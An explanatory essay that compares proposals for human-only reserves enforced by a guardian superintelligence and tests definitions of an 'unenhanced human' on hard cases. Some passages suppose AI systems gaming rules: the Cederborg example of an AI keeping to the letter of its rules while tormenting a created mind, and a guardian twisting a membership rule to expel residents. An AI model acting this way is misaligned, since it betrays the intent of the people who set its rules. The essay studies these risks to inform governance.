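# Who Belongs to a Human Reserve, and Who May Leave It

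## What a human reserve under a guardian AI is

A human reserve is a territory that its founders have set aside for biological humans and closed to some or all other minds. It could be the whole Earth, the Solar System or something much smaller. A guardian AI is a superintelligent AI that enforces the reserve's boundary and rules and that no resident can overrule. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "superintelligent" for a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually every task. Their rough yardstick is tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem.

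Neither a human reserve nor a guardian AI to run one exists, and little has been written directly about the idea. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Max Tegmark and a few others have sketched versions of it, and novelists have used it. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) proposed keeping Earth and its surroundings for humans and other Earth life, and said that nobody had yet analysed such a plan in depth. It left what should happen inside the boundary to later research. It also set aside people who merge with machines or move into computers, the group for whom a guardian would most need a rule.

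### Why anyone proposes a reserve

The main argument for a reserve is that biological humans would do badly in open competition with digital minds for land, energy and work, for reasons Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether an AI that was never human or an upload, which is a mind copied from a particular human brain.

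Anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind at once, as an adult with all its skills, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If firms keep making minds for as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, wages fall towards that running cost, which may be less than a human needs to live on. Shulman and Bostrom offer a hypothetical case in which the energy that supports one human for a month would support ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions.

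Genewein and colleagues add that digital minds can share what they learn almost directly, move from one computer to another, and restore themselves from backups. These advantages grow as computers improve. They calculate that if the trends of the past decade held for another ten years, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI instances than there are people alive. They stress how uncertain that extrapolation is, but the argument for a reserve would hold even if computing power grew far less.

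Shulman and Bostrom doubt that taxes and elections would protect the humans. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, and digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do. As the digital population grew, equal payments would shrink to an amount that could support a digital mind but not a human. If officials instead spent the money where it bought the most life, they would fund a year for a digital mind before a day for a human. Voting would fail too, because digital minds would be the overwhelming majority and could rewrite both the payments and the property law. A territorial boundary is meant to avoid these problems by taking a fixed amount of land out of the competition for resources, however many minds there are on the other side.

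A human reserve seems to need only a tiny share of the universe's resources. The Milky Way alone has between a hundred billion and a trillion stars, as Baum and Owe point out, so even a reserve the size of the Solar System would leave nearly everything to others. Shulman and Bostrom compare ways of dividing all resources and suggest that giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans could satisfy both sides almost completely, because the total would be so large. They do not say that the human share should be a place. A forum post, *Sanctuary for Humans*, also argues that people who fear being replaced cannot judge fairly what the rest of the universe should contain, and that a guaranteed refuge for everyone now alive would remove that fear.

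The whole idea faces objections. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral standing would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They note that even if communities may favour their own members over strangers, this would not justify excluding digital minds who already belong to the community. Baum and Owe consider letting humans and superior minds share the Earth, but reject this because a shared Earth would no longer be the Earth they want to preserve.

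### Why the reserve needs a guardian

A promise to leave the humans alone is worth little if the humans cannot hold anyone to it. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) considers how long such a promise would have to last. If a digital society had wars, revolutions and seizures of property as often as human societies have, but measured in its own, faster time, one human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one great upheaval a century and that the digital society runs a thousand times faster than ours. It would have an upheaval about every five weeks of our time, and someone who lived in the reserve for eighty years would have to come through about eight hundred of them unharmed.

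The reserve would also have to enforce its boundary internally, since any sufficiently powerful computer could house a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman think that a society in this position must be able to govern what happens on all such hardware, including privately owned machines. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a computer, report only whether a crime was under way, and then discard its memory of everything else. A human inspector could not do this, so a reserve meant to exclude digital minds would probably have to admit at least one, the guardian.

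As an alternative to a single guardian, Shulman and Bostrom suggest populating the outside world with a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who build the same wish into their successors. The difference might be slight for residents, since they could neither overrule a guardian nor outvote that majority.

The guardian resembles a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One of Bostrom's examples is a friendly superintelligent machine that only enforces certain background conditions and that people hardly notice from day to day. A guardian would not be a singleton if independent powers existed within reach of the reserve, though it might feel like one to the residents. A guardian with only the reserve's small share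 of the world's computing power could control the people inside and still lose to a determined civilisation outside, so it would need allies there, or a treaty that its neighbours had reasons to keep.

### A family at the boundary

The protected population is everyone the guardian's rules entitle to live in the reserve. The guardian uses a test, called the membership rule, to decide whether someone belongs to that population. An invented family can illustrate how such a test works. The mother has a memory implant, and the father has no implant or alteration of any kind. Doctors edited their daughter's genome when she was an embryo. An uncle lives with them and wants to upload. An aunt uploaded years ago, lives outside the reserve, and wants to come home.

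Whether the mother and daughter belong may depend on the word "enhancement", which means a change to body or brain that raises capacities beyond what treating illness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* presents a similar definition as standard, and notes that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on its use. Whether the mother's implant counts as one might therefore depend on why she has it.

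The uncle's and aunt's cases depend on whether a person can survive uploading. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that a person can, much as a patient survives a coma and wakes up. If they are right, the uncle is planning to emigrate and the aunt is a relative asking to return. If they are wrong and the procedure destroys the brain, the uncle is planning his death, and the mind asking to return is a very good likeness of a dead woman. The technology may also never arrive. Genewein and colleagues list uploading among the things that even a superintelligence might be unable to do.

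### Four decisions without an appeal

The guardian has to decide who belongs to the reserve, who may leave, who may enter or return, and who inherits. Human governments already decide such things at their borders and in their courts, often badly, but the people they wrong can sue, help vote the government out, or slip past the border. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, discusses this kind of evasion. Human officials have limited time and attention, so they catch only some rule-breakers. AI enforcers could catch nearly everyone, and Kolt expects that such "perfect enforcement" would crush civil disobedience and could punish people before they could challenge a law in court.

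If a human office decided membership, the mother might keep her implant secret for life, and if an official found it, she could argue her case before a judge. The guardian would find it at once. If the penalty is expulsion, she would also lose her place in the community whose rule she wants to contest. Founders could write "unenhanced humans only" into the rules, but whoever applies those words to implants and edited embryos decides what they mean. Kolt warns that AI systems may reason about law in ways that humans cannot follow, in which case the mother might never learn why she did not qualify.

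**Who may leave.** A right of exit is a resident's entitlement to leave the reserve, or to leave the protected population by changing themselves. A resident can do either without the other. The father could walk out and remain what he is, while the uncle could leave the protected population and stay in the house, if the computer that ran him were in the basement. It also matters how many people use the right. The usual measure is retention, the share of people raised in a community who stay in it as adults.

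Exit is also a check on whoever rules. Bostrom notes that when an ordinary state goes bad, the damage is limited because people emigrate, rivals overtake it or intervene, and better-run neighbours supply ideas and an example. None of these limits applies to a bad singleton. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues on economic grounds that competition restrains a greedy superintelligence when humans can flee to a rival. When a single superintelligence has them trapped, its stake in what they produce still keeps it from destroying them, but they fare worse. Residents of a reserve might produce nothing their guardian wants. This second restraint would then be missing too, and a guardian that closed the exits would remove the only check that does not depend on its own good design.

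Leaving may also be hard to complete, because anyone who holds a saved copy of a digital mind can start it again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore suggests that digital people might need a right to exit certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected. The uncle would need that protection from whoever governs the place he goes to, since his old guardian may have no power there.

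**Who may enter or return.** The two possible mistakes in the aunt's case are more unequal than in ordinary immigration. If the guardian wrongly turns her away, she loses her home and her family loses her. If it wrongly lets her in, the reserve may have admitted a mind that can make a million copies of itself, the kind of mind its founders built it to keep out. A cautious guardian would therefore tend to refuse. If a human border office refused too many people, relatives, newspapers and courts could press it to change, and some of those it refused would get in anyway. The aunt's family can plead with the guardian but cannot make it reconsider. Yet occasional unauthorized entries, which a country can tolerate, might destroy a reserve, so the strictness that wrongs the aunt is also part of what the founders wanted.

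A reserve needs inheritance rules for people who upload, because land in a closed territory is scarce and digital owners need not grow old. The rules must settle whether the uncle's share of the house passes to his niece on the day he uploads, as if he had died, and whether the aunt may inherit a house she is not allowed to live in. If uploads can keep land in the reserve forever, the residents could end up as tenants of people outside it. But if uploads forfeit everything they own, the uncle can use his right to leave only by becoming destitute. The effects of a mistake build up over generations. A human legislature that noticed them could tax land or change inheritance law, but residents under a guardian could do this only if the founders had left them a way.

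Lock-in is a state in which those who live under a rule or institution can no longer change it. Other writers use the word more loosely. *what is lock in*, a forum post that collects definitions, includes one under which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A membership rule that every generation freely voted to keep would meet that definition, even though the voters could have dropped it. The post also quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, for whom a singleton AI with unchanging values is enough to lock those values in. A guardian need not have unchanging values. Bostrom allows for a singleton whose inhabitants decide its goals, and founders could build a guardian that accepts amendments from the residents. Once it was running, though, only its design would make it keep accepting them.

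## What the published proposals say about who belongs and who may leave

Few proposals for a human reserve include its rules. Most are mainly about another subject, such as how people would live once robots had taken their jobs or what should happen to the rest of the universe, and cover membership and leaving in a paragraph or two. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) comes closest to a draft law.

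### Banishment with severance pay

In Moravec's forecast for about 2050, robot companies do nearly all the work, and humans live on the taxes those companies pay. Only humans can vote. Moravec has few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because their makers can build them to enjoy it. Digital minds therefore live all over Earth as servants and companies, and only the free ones have to stay off the planet.

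The companies, rather than a single guardian AI, enforce human law in this reserve. The law is built into their software and requires them to act together against any robot or company that breaks it. Anti-monopoly rules split up companies that grow too large. Residents can change the rules by voting, which most later proposals don't let them do. But Moravec also expects the companies to study their customers so closely that they can steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", which would make their votes a weak check on the companies.

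Residents may improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants to go further, or to become a robot, must renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, but after that they receive no help or interference from Earth.

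Moravec arrived at this rule by rejecting two simpler ones. If the law banned radical enhancement outright, some people would do it in secret, and he foresees "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. If the law allowed everything, transformed people with great power and little accountability might trample the planet, perhaps by accident. The severance pay gives people who might have enhanced themselves in secret a reason to declare it and leave. Moravec also wants the law to limit the powers that companies can sell to people, so that residents would have trouble buying forbidden enhancements.

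In the invented family from the previous section, the mother with the memory implant and the daughter with the edited genome could probably both stay, since Moravec's test depends on how capable a person is, not how they became so. He does not say where the bounds lie or whether they would move. If the law set the bounds relative to the average resident, a population that became slightly more capable each generation could end up far more capable than the first residents without anyone breaking the law.

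The uncle who wants to upload would have to leave Earth. Moravec adds that voters might let him leave behind a copy of himself psychologically modified to prefer staying, while a bolder copy emigrated. The essay doesn't cover the aunt who wants to come home. She has given up her right to live on Earth, though the voters could presumably give it back.

Her case is harder than it looks, because Moravec also expects robot doctors to rebuild living people from "fragments or digital recordings". A resident who died in an accident could then be stored as a file for a month and return as a citizen. The aunt is also a recording of a human, but a computer has been running her. Moravec's law would need a reason to let the resident keep citizenship after a month in storage while denying it to the aunt because she spent years as a running program.

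Moravec reused the essay's title and much of its wording for a chapter of his book *Robot* (1998). In a mailing-list message headed *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, Jim Fehlinger (2001) copied out the main passages with page numbers, including the banishment, the severance pay and the statement that ex-humans will be "free of any mandatory laws" from the start. The clause on legal standing comes from the 1993 essay, but readers of the book describe the same bargain. Fehlinger summarised it as a demand to "resign from the human race" in an earlier message, which Samantha Atkins (2001) quoted in a reply. In a short review of *Robot*, barry_sweezey writes of people giving up their legal personhood.

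Emigrants might not live long after banishment. Moravec calls them, and the companies that have lost their ties to Earth, "Exes". He expects Exes to redesign themselves continually and compete for space, materials and energy, and thinks any that fall behind are likely to be eaten. This may be the usual fate of people who "dally too long on slow Earth" before they leave. Fehlinger's extracts from the book show some emigrants spending their severance pay on fast starships to flee the solar system, and others negotiating in advance the terms on which a larger Ex will absorb them.

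Atkins, who had not seen such a passage, thought it extremely unlikely that Exes would lie in wait for newcomers. She argued that space is vast and that those already there would value extra minds and viewpoints. If Moravec is correct, though, the right to leave becomes less valuable every year. Someone born on Earth in 2150 would have the same legal right as the first emigrants but would be much less likely to survive leaving.

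Moravec did not mean the reserve to be permanent either. In his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he compares humanity to an elderly parent whose grown children can be persuaded to provide a comfortable retirement. He expects "tame" superintelligences to protect and support people "for a while", but says the future belongs to the wild ones. In a line Fehlinger copied from the book, Moravec writes that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something among the Exes will sooner or later harm the earthlings.

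### Zones and sectors on a shared Earth

Someone who breaks Moravec's limit has to leave the planet, but Max Tegmark imagined arrangements in which they could move somewhere nearby instead. His *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a range of possible futures after superintelligence. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve of them in a line or two each, and two of the twelve have rules about who may live where.

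In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because they all respect property rights. Some land is set aside as human-only zones, which exclude technologically enhanced biological organisms and machines with human-level intelligence. Owners there may not sell land to non-humans.

This membership rule is stricter than Moravec's. The mother's implant might disqualify her even if she remained ordinary, and the daughter's place would depend on whether embryo editing counts as enhancement. But the penalty is milder, because humans and machines mix in other zones on the same planet. The uncle could upload and still live close enough for his family to visit.

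Without the ban on land sales, a machine could buy up the zone by offering each owner a fortune. Each owner might do well to accept, but the last few humans would end up surrounded. The ban prevents this by taking away one of the owners' property rights, which is odd in a libertarian scheme, though a group of owners could agree to it by contract. The ban would not apply to an owner who kept their land but stopped being human, as the uncle would.

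Tegmark doubts that the arrangement would last. The machines would be far more powerful than the humans and would stay off the land only as long as they respected property rights.

The AI in the "benevolent dictator" scenario is nearly a guardian AI in the full sense. It is a superintelligence that runs society and enforces strict rules, and Conn notes that most people are glad of it. It divides the world into sectors for different ways of life and lets people move freely between them. Some rules apply everywhere and others only in one sector. Anyone who breaks a local rule can choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. The AI also teaches all children that other sectors exist and that they may move there.

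A sector for unenhanced humans would fit easily into this system. If the guardian found the mother's implant, the mother could accept whatever penalty the sector imposed or leave for good. This choice limits how cruel the sector can be, because nobody has to endure a punishment they think is worse than exile. It gives less protection to someone whose whole family lives there, since exile may be the worst punishment they could face.

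However, the residents cannot leave the dictator, because every sector has the same ruler. Moving between sectors puts pressure on the local rules but not on the AI that enforces them. Thompson's argument that competition restrains a superintelligence doesn't apply here, because it depends on people being able to flee to a rival ruler.

Tegmark's own objections are mostly about what residents would lack. They could choose among societies but not shape the one they chose, and life may feel pointless when an AI has already solved every serious problem. Some would also be outraged by what happened in other sectors and afraid that their children would move there. Parents in a strict sector would therefore resent few things more than the lesson that gives children a real choice.

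A third scenario has no membership rule and leaves open who counts as human. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from building another, and it interferes with people as little as that goal allows. In Conn's summary, cyborgs exist in this world and so do helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, but technological progress has stopped for good. The gatekeeper has no reason to inspect the mother's implant unless it could grow into something far more intelligent. But everyone has to live with the limit on what people can build, including those who would gladly have moved somewhere without one.

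### People alive now, or humans in general

The reserves that Moravec and Tegmark describe both protect a kind of being. A founder could instead protect particular people. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* shifts between the two without acknowledging the difference. It begins with a commitment to particular people, providing sanctuary for "all currently alive humans", but a few sentences later it reserves the Earth or the solar system forever for a kind, "humans and humans only".

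To keep the first promise, the guardian would need a list of names. A listed person who got an implant would still be the same person and keep their place. So would the uncle after uploading, and the aunt, if people survive the procedure. Nobody born after the founding would be on the list. With ordinary lifespans, it would be empty in about 120 years, and the guardian could then release the land for other uses. If medicine ended ageing, the list might never be empty, and people born later would live indefinitely as guests of the founding generation.

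To keep the second promise, the guardian would need a definition. A baby born five hundred years from now would qualify, but the aunt probably would not, even though she was alive when the founders made their commitment. The word "only" could exclude people whom the first promise was meant to reassure.

The post's main argument, that a guaranteed refuge would free people to judge the future without fear, supports the list better than the definition. Only living people can make that judgement, so a promise to them would be enough. Most would also want to know that their children and grandchildren were safe, but if the promise covers descendants, someone has to decide whether an edited child or a copy of an upload counts as one.

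*Sanctuary for Humans* also says that people now alive would resist being "modified" as well as being replaced, but it does not say what happens to someone who wants to be modified. In the comments below the post, one reader thinks that most people would damage themselves if they could redesign their own minds, and imagines many religious believers asking for complete certainty in God and getting it. Another replies that individuals should at least have a say over their own minds, and that becoming smarter should be one of the first options open to them. The first reader's worry would give a guardian a reason to restrict enhancement even if enhanced people were no danger to anyone else.

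Baum and Owe would protect a wider category, "humans and other Earth-life". They leave open where the boundary runs, what to do with the cosmos beyond it, and what to do on Earth. Their idea of preservation lets humanity change within some range but not go extinct. They do not say how much change would take people out of that range, and they set aside merged and uploaded humans.

Baum and Owe also reject any preference for a species merely because it is that species. On their view, if the aunt thinks and feels as she did before, a guardian who turned her away would need a reason other than that she is not *Homo sapiens*, such as the danger that she might multiply.

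The proposal comes close to banning people from leaving. It assumes that Earth-life plays no part in remaking the rest of the cosmos and gives it no opportunity to expand beyond Earth's vicinity. Humans might also have to accept limits on space missions and even on astronomy. The proposal counts this as a small loss because humans have so far sent only five probes towards interstellar space. That assessment is for Earth-life as a whole, however, and the loss might be total for a resident who wanted to leave.

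The novels that Baum and Owe list as forerunners place the boundary elsewhere. In Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), Earth is home to both biological and enhanced humans, so the mother and daughter could both live there, while minds without bodies run on computers throughout the solar system. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), the AIs take Earth and the inner solar system and force humans to move outwards.

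### A sealed galaxy

The LessWrong note *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, by KH, gives the guardian fewer tasks than almost any other proposal but leaves it many more decisions. AGI is AI with abilities as general as a human's, and "fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. KH thinks nobody should start this process, but that anyone who does should make sure each human now alive can choose to live in a galaxy where AGI is banned forever.

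One AI would remain there to enforce the ban, and KH expects it would always have to be more capable than the residents. It would do nothing else, even if the residents set up a fascist state or were about to kill themselves with an engineered disease. Tegmark's dictator would offer a way out to someone who broke an unjust local rule, but in KH's galaxy a persecuted resident would have to escape without help.

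A whole galaxy is a modest request if, as KH estimates, there are about ten reachable galaxies for every person alive. KH would call the process a massive failure if it left each person with less than a thousandth of an equal share, or a hundredth of a galaxy. Even at that minimum, a hundred people could pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves.

KH limits the choice to people now alive. It argues that each of them has projects, traditions and ways of thinking that could go on developing without end, and that these deserve much more respect than those that merely possible people might have had. This reasoning supports a list of existing people rather than a definition of humanity. But it would apply equally to the settlers' children as soon as they existed, and the note gives them no choice of their own.

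KH is unusually careful about how people choose. It says that AIs should influence people's thinking as little as possible before they are asked, and that any manipulation that has already happened should be reversed. Ideally, people would answer as they would have before AGI. This protects them from persuasion by AIs, but it could also bind a woman who has lived happily among AIs for thirty years to what she thought at twenty.

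Once people have moved, the galaxy is sealed. Nothing outside may affect it, and the residents should probably not be able to see what is happening elsewhere. This could be done by picking a galaxy so remote that the expansion of the universe keeps all outside activity out of sight, and freezing the settlers for the long wait. KH does not say whether anyone may leave, but at such distances residents probably could not reach the others anyway. Tegmark's AI tells every child about the other places to live, but a child in the sealed galaxy could not go to them or find out what they were like.

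KH deliberately leaves enhancement open. The note raises the questions of whether people could gradually add technological parts to themselves until the parts did more of the thinking than the brain did, and whether uploading would be acceptable. KH favors letting humans become vastly more intelligent, provided that they do it slowly and carefully, but expresses doubt that anyone could write a ban in advance that allowed this. The note suggests that the founders could perhaps say just that, because the AI will have to make many subtle decisions about interpretation anyway.

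In effect, this lets the guardian decide who belongs. A strict guardian might treat the mother's implant as the first step in a forbidden series. A lenient one might allow each small change until, after thousands of years, the residents had become the kind of minds they had moved there to avoid. The residents could not appeal, and no one outside would be watching, so they would depend entirely on the guardian's judgement of what "slowly" and "carefully" mean.

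KH also sketches variants:

- The ban could last for 100 or 1,000 years. Humanity could then take up AI after more thought, and the founders' words would have to keep their meaning only for that long.
- Each person could branch into two copies, one in the sealed galaxy and one in the world with AI. Unlike Moravec, KH does not suggest altering either copy to make it content.
- The AI could make death largely optional. In one version, it revives people who die in some other place that has no contact with the galaxy, which would be a kind of exit, although residents could use it only by dying.
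- The AI could act as warden of a democratic system. KH immediately asks what it should do if the people want to change that system, and does not answer.
- There could be many galaxies with different rules, and people could choose one or more to live in.

A commenter objects to the last of these because splitting humanity into a million or a billion galaxies, according to how much AI each person could tolerate, would end its unity. The commenter would prefer something between perfect isolation and being dragged into the future. The objection is weaker against a single shared reserve, though even that would separate the father from the uncle if they chose differently.

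KH concedes two larger criticisms. People who start runaway self-improvement will probably fail to secure this option even if they try, and if they could secure it, they could probably offer something better. KH keeps the proposal mainly as an aid to clear thinking. KH argues that anyone who trusts an AI with the whole future should be able to picture it protecting one fragile human place for trillions of years. Trying to picture this is meant to show them how much they are assuming.

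### A territory for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes separation to its limit by giving each person their own utopia. With only one owner per territory, nobody has to agree on a membership rule. But owners will want company, and an AI can create companions for them, so the proposal needs rules for those minds.

In the discussion below the post, Thomas Cederborg describes two such rules. A new mind must enthusiastically consent to its own creation, and nobody may torture it. Cederborg shows how a clever AI could obey both and still do terrible harm. Suppose Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia, and believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve, who lives elsewhere, is a heretic. Bob's AI cannot do anything to Steve, so it creates a man Steve might have become under other circumstances. This man believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents. Nobody tortures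 him, but he suffers horribly because of how his own mind works. Steve regards the man as a version of himself and is horrified.

Roko answers that the full rules would forbid people to use their utopias as weapons, and that a "cosmic block" could prevent Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg thinks patches like these are hopeless, because an AI that wants to hurt someone and is cleverer than the people who wrote the rules will always find another gap. In Cederborg's view, Steve's safety depends on what the AIs want, and Steve should have some influence over that. Roko admits to having no fully satisfactory answer.

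A shared reserve would have the same weakness. A guardian that wanted to get rid of certain residents could follow its membership rule exactly and still decide that their vaccines counted as enhancement. Careful drafting helps when a guardian is trying to do what the founders meant, but Cederborg's example suggests that it would help very little when the guardian is not.

Roko also suggests letting people stop things in other utopias that they cannot bear. Anyone could cancel a computation by giving up resources equal to those it uses, and both sets of resources would then be destroyed. Roko expects the prospect of this loss to make people negotiate. Cederborg points out that ten people with simple tastes could use the mechanism to destroy nine people they disliked. If everyone starts with one unit, the ten give up nine units between them and still have one to share, which may be enough for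 them. Residents of a human reserve would own a tiny part of a rich universe, so under a rule like this, others could destroy them by giving up a small share of their own resources.

### The rules side by side

The table leaves out Roko's proposal, which has no shared territory. "Open" means the proposal raises a question without settling it, and a dash means it gives no rule.

| Proposal | Who belongs | Enhancement | Leaving | Returning | Children | Digital minds | Duration |
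|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | People with legal standing as humans | Allowed within "broad human bounds" | Required of anyone who exceeds the bounds, with severance pay | – | – | Serve on Earth without a vote; free ones live in space | "For a while" |
| Tegmark, libertarian utopia | Unenhanced humans, in human-only zones | Not allowed in those zones | To other zones | – | – | Human-level machines must live in other zones | As long as machines respect property |
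| Tegmark, benevolent dictator | Anyone who keeps the sector's rules | Depends on the sector | Free movement between sectors, but none beyond the AI's rule | Free, except after banishment | AI teaches all of them that they may move | A superintelligence governs | – |
| Baum and Owe | Humans and other Earth-life | Change within an unstated range; merged humans set aside | No expansion beyond Earth's vicinity | – | – | Uploads set aside | No end date |
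| *Sanctuary for Humans* | People now alive, or all humans | – | – | – | Excluded by the first wording, included by the second | Excluded by "humans only" | Forever |
| KH | Each person now alive who chooses it | Open; the guardian interprets | –, but the galaxy is sealed | –, but the galaxy is sealed | – | AGI banned except for the enforcer; uploads open | Forever, or 100 or 1,000 years |

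## Testing definitions of an unenhanced human on hard cases

Most of the proposals in the table rely on a definition of "human" or "unenhanced" that nobody has written. A guardian would need one precise enough to apply to every resident. Founders could choose from at least six kinds of rule:

1. Genome: a person belongs if the DNA in their cells falls within the range that occurs among humans whose genes nobody has edited.
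2. Descent: a person belongs if both their biological parents belonged, and so on back to the founding generation.
3. Biological brain: a person belongs if living human cells do all their thinking.
4. Capacity ceiling: a person belongs if none of their measured abilities exceeds a set limit.
5. Treatment only: a person belongs if nobody has altered their body or brain except to treat illness.
6. Register: a person belongs if their name is on a list of people alive on a given date.

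Nearly everyone would agree on some cases. A reserve for unenhanced humans should keep the father of the invented family, anyone with a vaccination, a deaf person who hears with a cochlear implant, and a patient whose doctors have treated a genetic disease. Founders who wanted to escape competition from digital minds would also want to exclude uploads such as the aunt, whether or not that is fair to her. The uncle is an ordinary resident until he uploads, and then his case is the same as the aunt's. People disagree about the mother's memory implant and the daughter's edited genome, so either answer is acceptable in those cases, but a usable rule should at least give one.

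### Genomes and parents

The genome rule has the most legal writing behind it. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) contains a draft "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". Governments that joined would have to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a clone, or with an embryo, egg or sperm deliberately given heritable genetic changes, and could not opt out of any clause. The three lawyers feared that the search for better children would eventually produce a new species, which might regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first to prevent this. Gregory Stock, a critic whom they cite, thought such a treaty unenforceable because every country would gain by defecting and capturing the market.

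The draft defines "embryo" and "reproductive cell" but not a human genome, which it doesn't need to define because it regulates what doctors do. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the genome also covers practices. *Heritable human genome editing* reports that the declaration calls for a committee to identify practices that may violate human dignity, and gives changes to the germ line (the cells that pass genes to children) as an example. Vagueness has helped governments to agree. In 2005 a United Nations committee narrowly approved a non-binding declaration against human cloning, and McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning* reports one diplomat's remark that the text was deliberately ambiguous.

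A guardian checking residents would need to settle on a definition, and a literal one would not work. Every baby has several dozen mutations that neither parent carries, so a guardian that compared babies with a fixed catalogue of human DNA would turn nearly all of them away. If it allowed some new mutations, the daughter would probably pass. Suppose her doctors replaced a disease-causing variant with the version most people have. Her genome would look like that of a child who had been lucky, and only the clinic's records would show the edit. The guardian could exclude her because of those records, but it would be punishing her for something other people did before she was born. The preamble to the draft treaty includes this concern, that modified people would be "treated unequally or deprived of their human rights".

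The rule does worse with patients. In the first CRISPR treatment that regulators approved, for sickle cell disease, doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, cut the DNA at a site that normally switches off the fetal form of haemoglobin, and put the cells back. The treated cells still carry the sickle cell mutation and now also carry a deliberate change, so by a strict genome test the patient was closer to the human range before treatment.

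The rule would also have to specify how many of a body's cells it covers. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice in which researchers grew the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from human-derived cells. Much of their brain tissue would pass, though nobody would call these mice residents. The mother would also pass, however many implants she had in her head, because implants do not change DNA.

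The descent rule deals easily with all the medical cases. Mostaque (2026) defends it in *Personhood in the Intelligence Age*, arguing that what makes someone a person is the kind of beginning they had. The paper is about who counts as a person, a broader question than who may live in a reserve, but its test would work as a membership rule. Mostaque argues that nobody owns or authors a human who is born, while an artifact is property from the moment someone makes it. Editing an embryo changes the properties of a being who already belongs to the human line, so the daughter is a member. An AI trained on everything humans have written is not a member, because learning from human writing does not make it part of that line.

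Mostaque's second argument is political and doesn't depend on the first. Any quality that people have more or less of is a "dial", and whoever controls the state can turn it until it excludes the people they dislike. Descent from humans has no degrees, which is a good reason to prefer it where no one has authority over the guardian. Even so, real descent rules have run into plenty of problems over the generations, as the next section describes.

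Uploads are harder for Mostaque. The aunt had human parents, so if she survived uploading, descent alone would admit her. Mostaque also requires that a person be something of which there can be only one, which excludes her because an upload can be copied. But identical twins begin as a single embryo that splits, so ordinary human lives sometimes branch too. Engineers might also house the aunt in a machine that made copying physically impossible. Mostaque mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which machines become persons once nobody can copy them any more. By that reasoning, the aunt would have a strong claim to return to the reserve from such a machine, since she has human parents and would have no duplicate.

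A definition based on descent also places no limit on enhancement. The mother could extend her implant until she could outthink everyone else in the reserve combined, and she would still qualify because her parentage would not have changed. Mostaque, having rejected every test of capability, would accept this result, but founders who wanted a reserve for unenhanced humans could not.

### A brain made of living cells

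Founders who mainly feared digital minds might prefer a rule based on what a resident thinks with. No legal text contains such a rule, but KH comes close to arguing for one by raising the concern that added parts could gradually come to do more of the thinking than the brain does.

The rule has to distinguish thinking from carrying signals. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses and sends them to the auditory nerve. The brain still does the hearing, although a small computer selects which parts of the sound to send. If carrying signals doesn't count as thinking, the cochlear implant user stays. The mother's implant stores memories, which is part of what neurons do, so she would probably have to leave.

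A broader ban on computers would expel people nobody wants to exclude. In *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus*, Jaynes (2021) tried out a definition of a "natural" human as a member of *Homo sapiens* with naturally produced genes and typical human traits, such as language and the use of tools, that need no computer to function. Jaynes then considered a patient with a pacemaker, which may contain a computer, and someone whose corrective lenses contain one. Jaynes called it presumptuous to offer any specific definition, partly because people regard each new tool as natural once they are used to it.

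A ban on electronics could also miss some enhancements. In November 2026 the brain-implant company Neuralink received a US patent on an interface made of living neurons. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that technicians would grow the neurons outside the body and place them on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons' activity, and light would send signals to them. A resident with this interface would have grafted neurons throughout their brain and a fast connection to a computer. Whether they passed would depend on whether the guardian thought their thinking happened in the brain or in the computer.

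Even a clear definition of thinking would not solve the problem of gradual replacement. Surgeons could replace one of the mother's neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. She would behave as before, and no one would expel her over one cell. The surgeons could then replace another neuron, and another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so after about 86 billion operations, none noticeable on its own, she would have no living neurons left.

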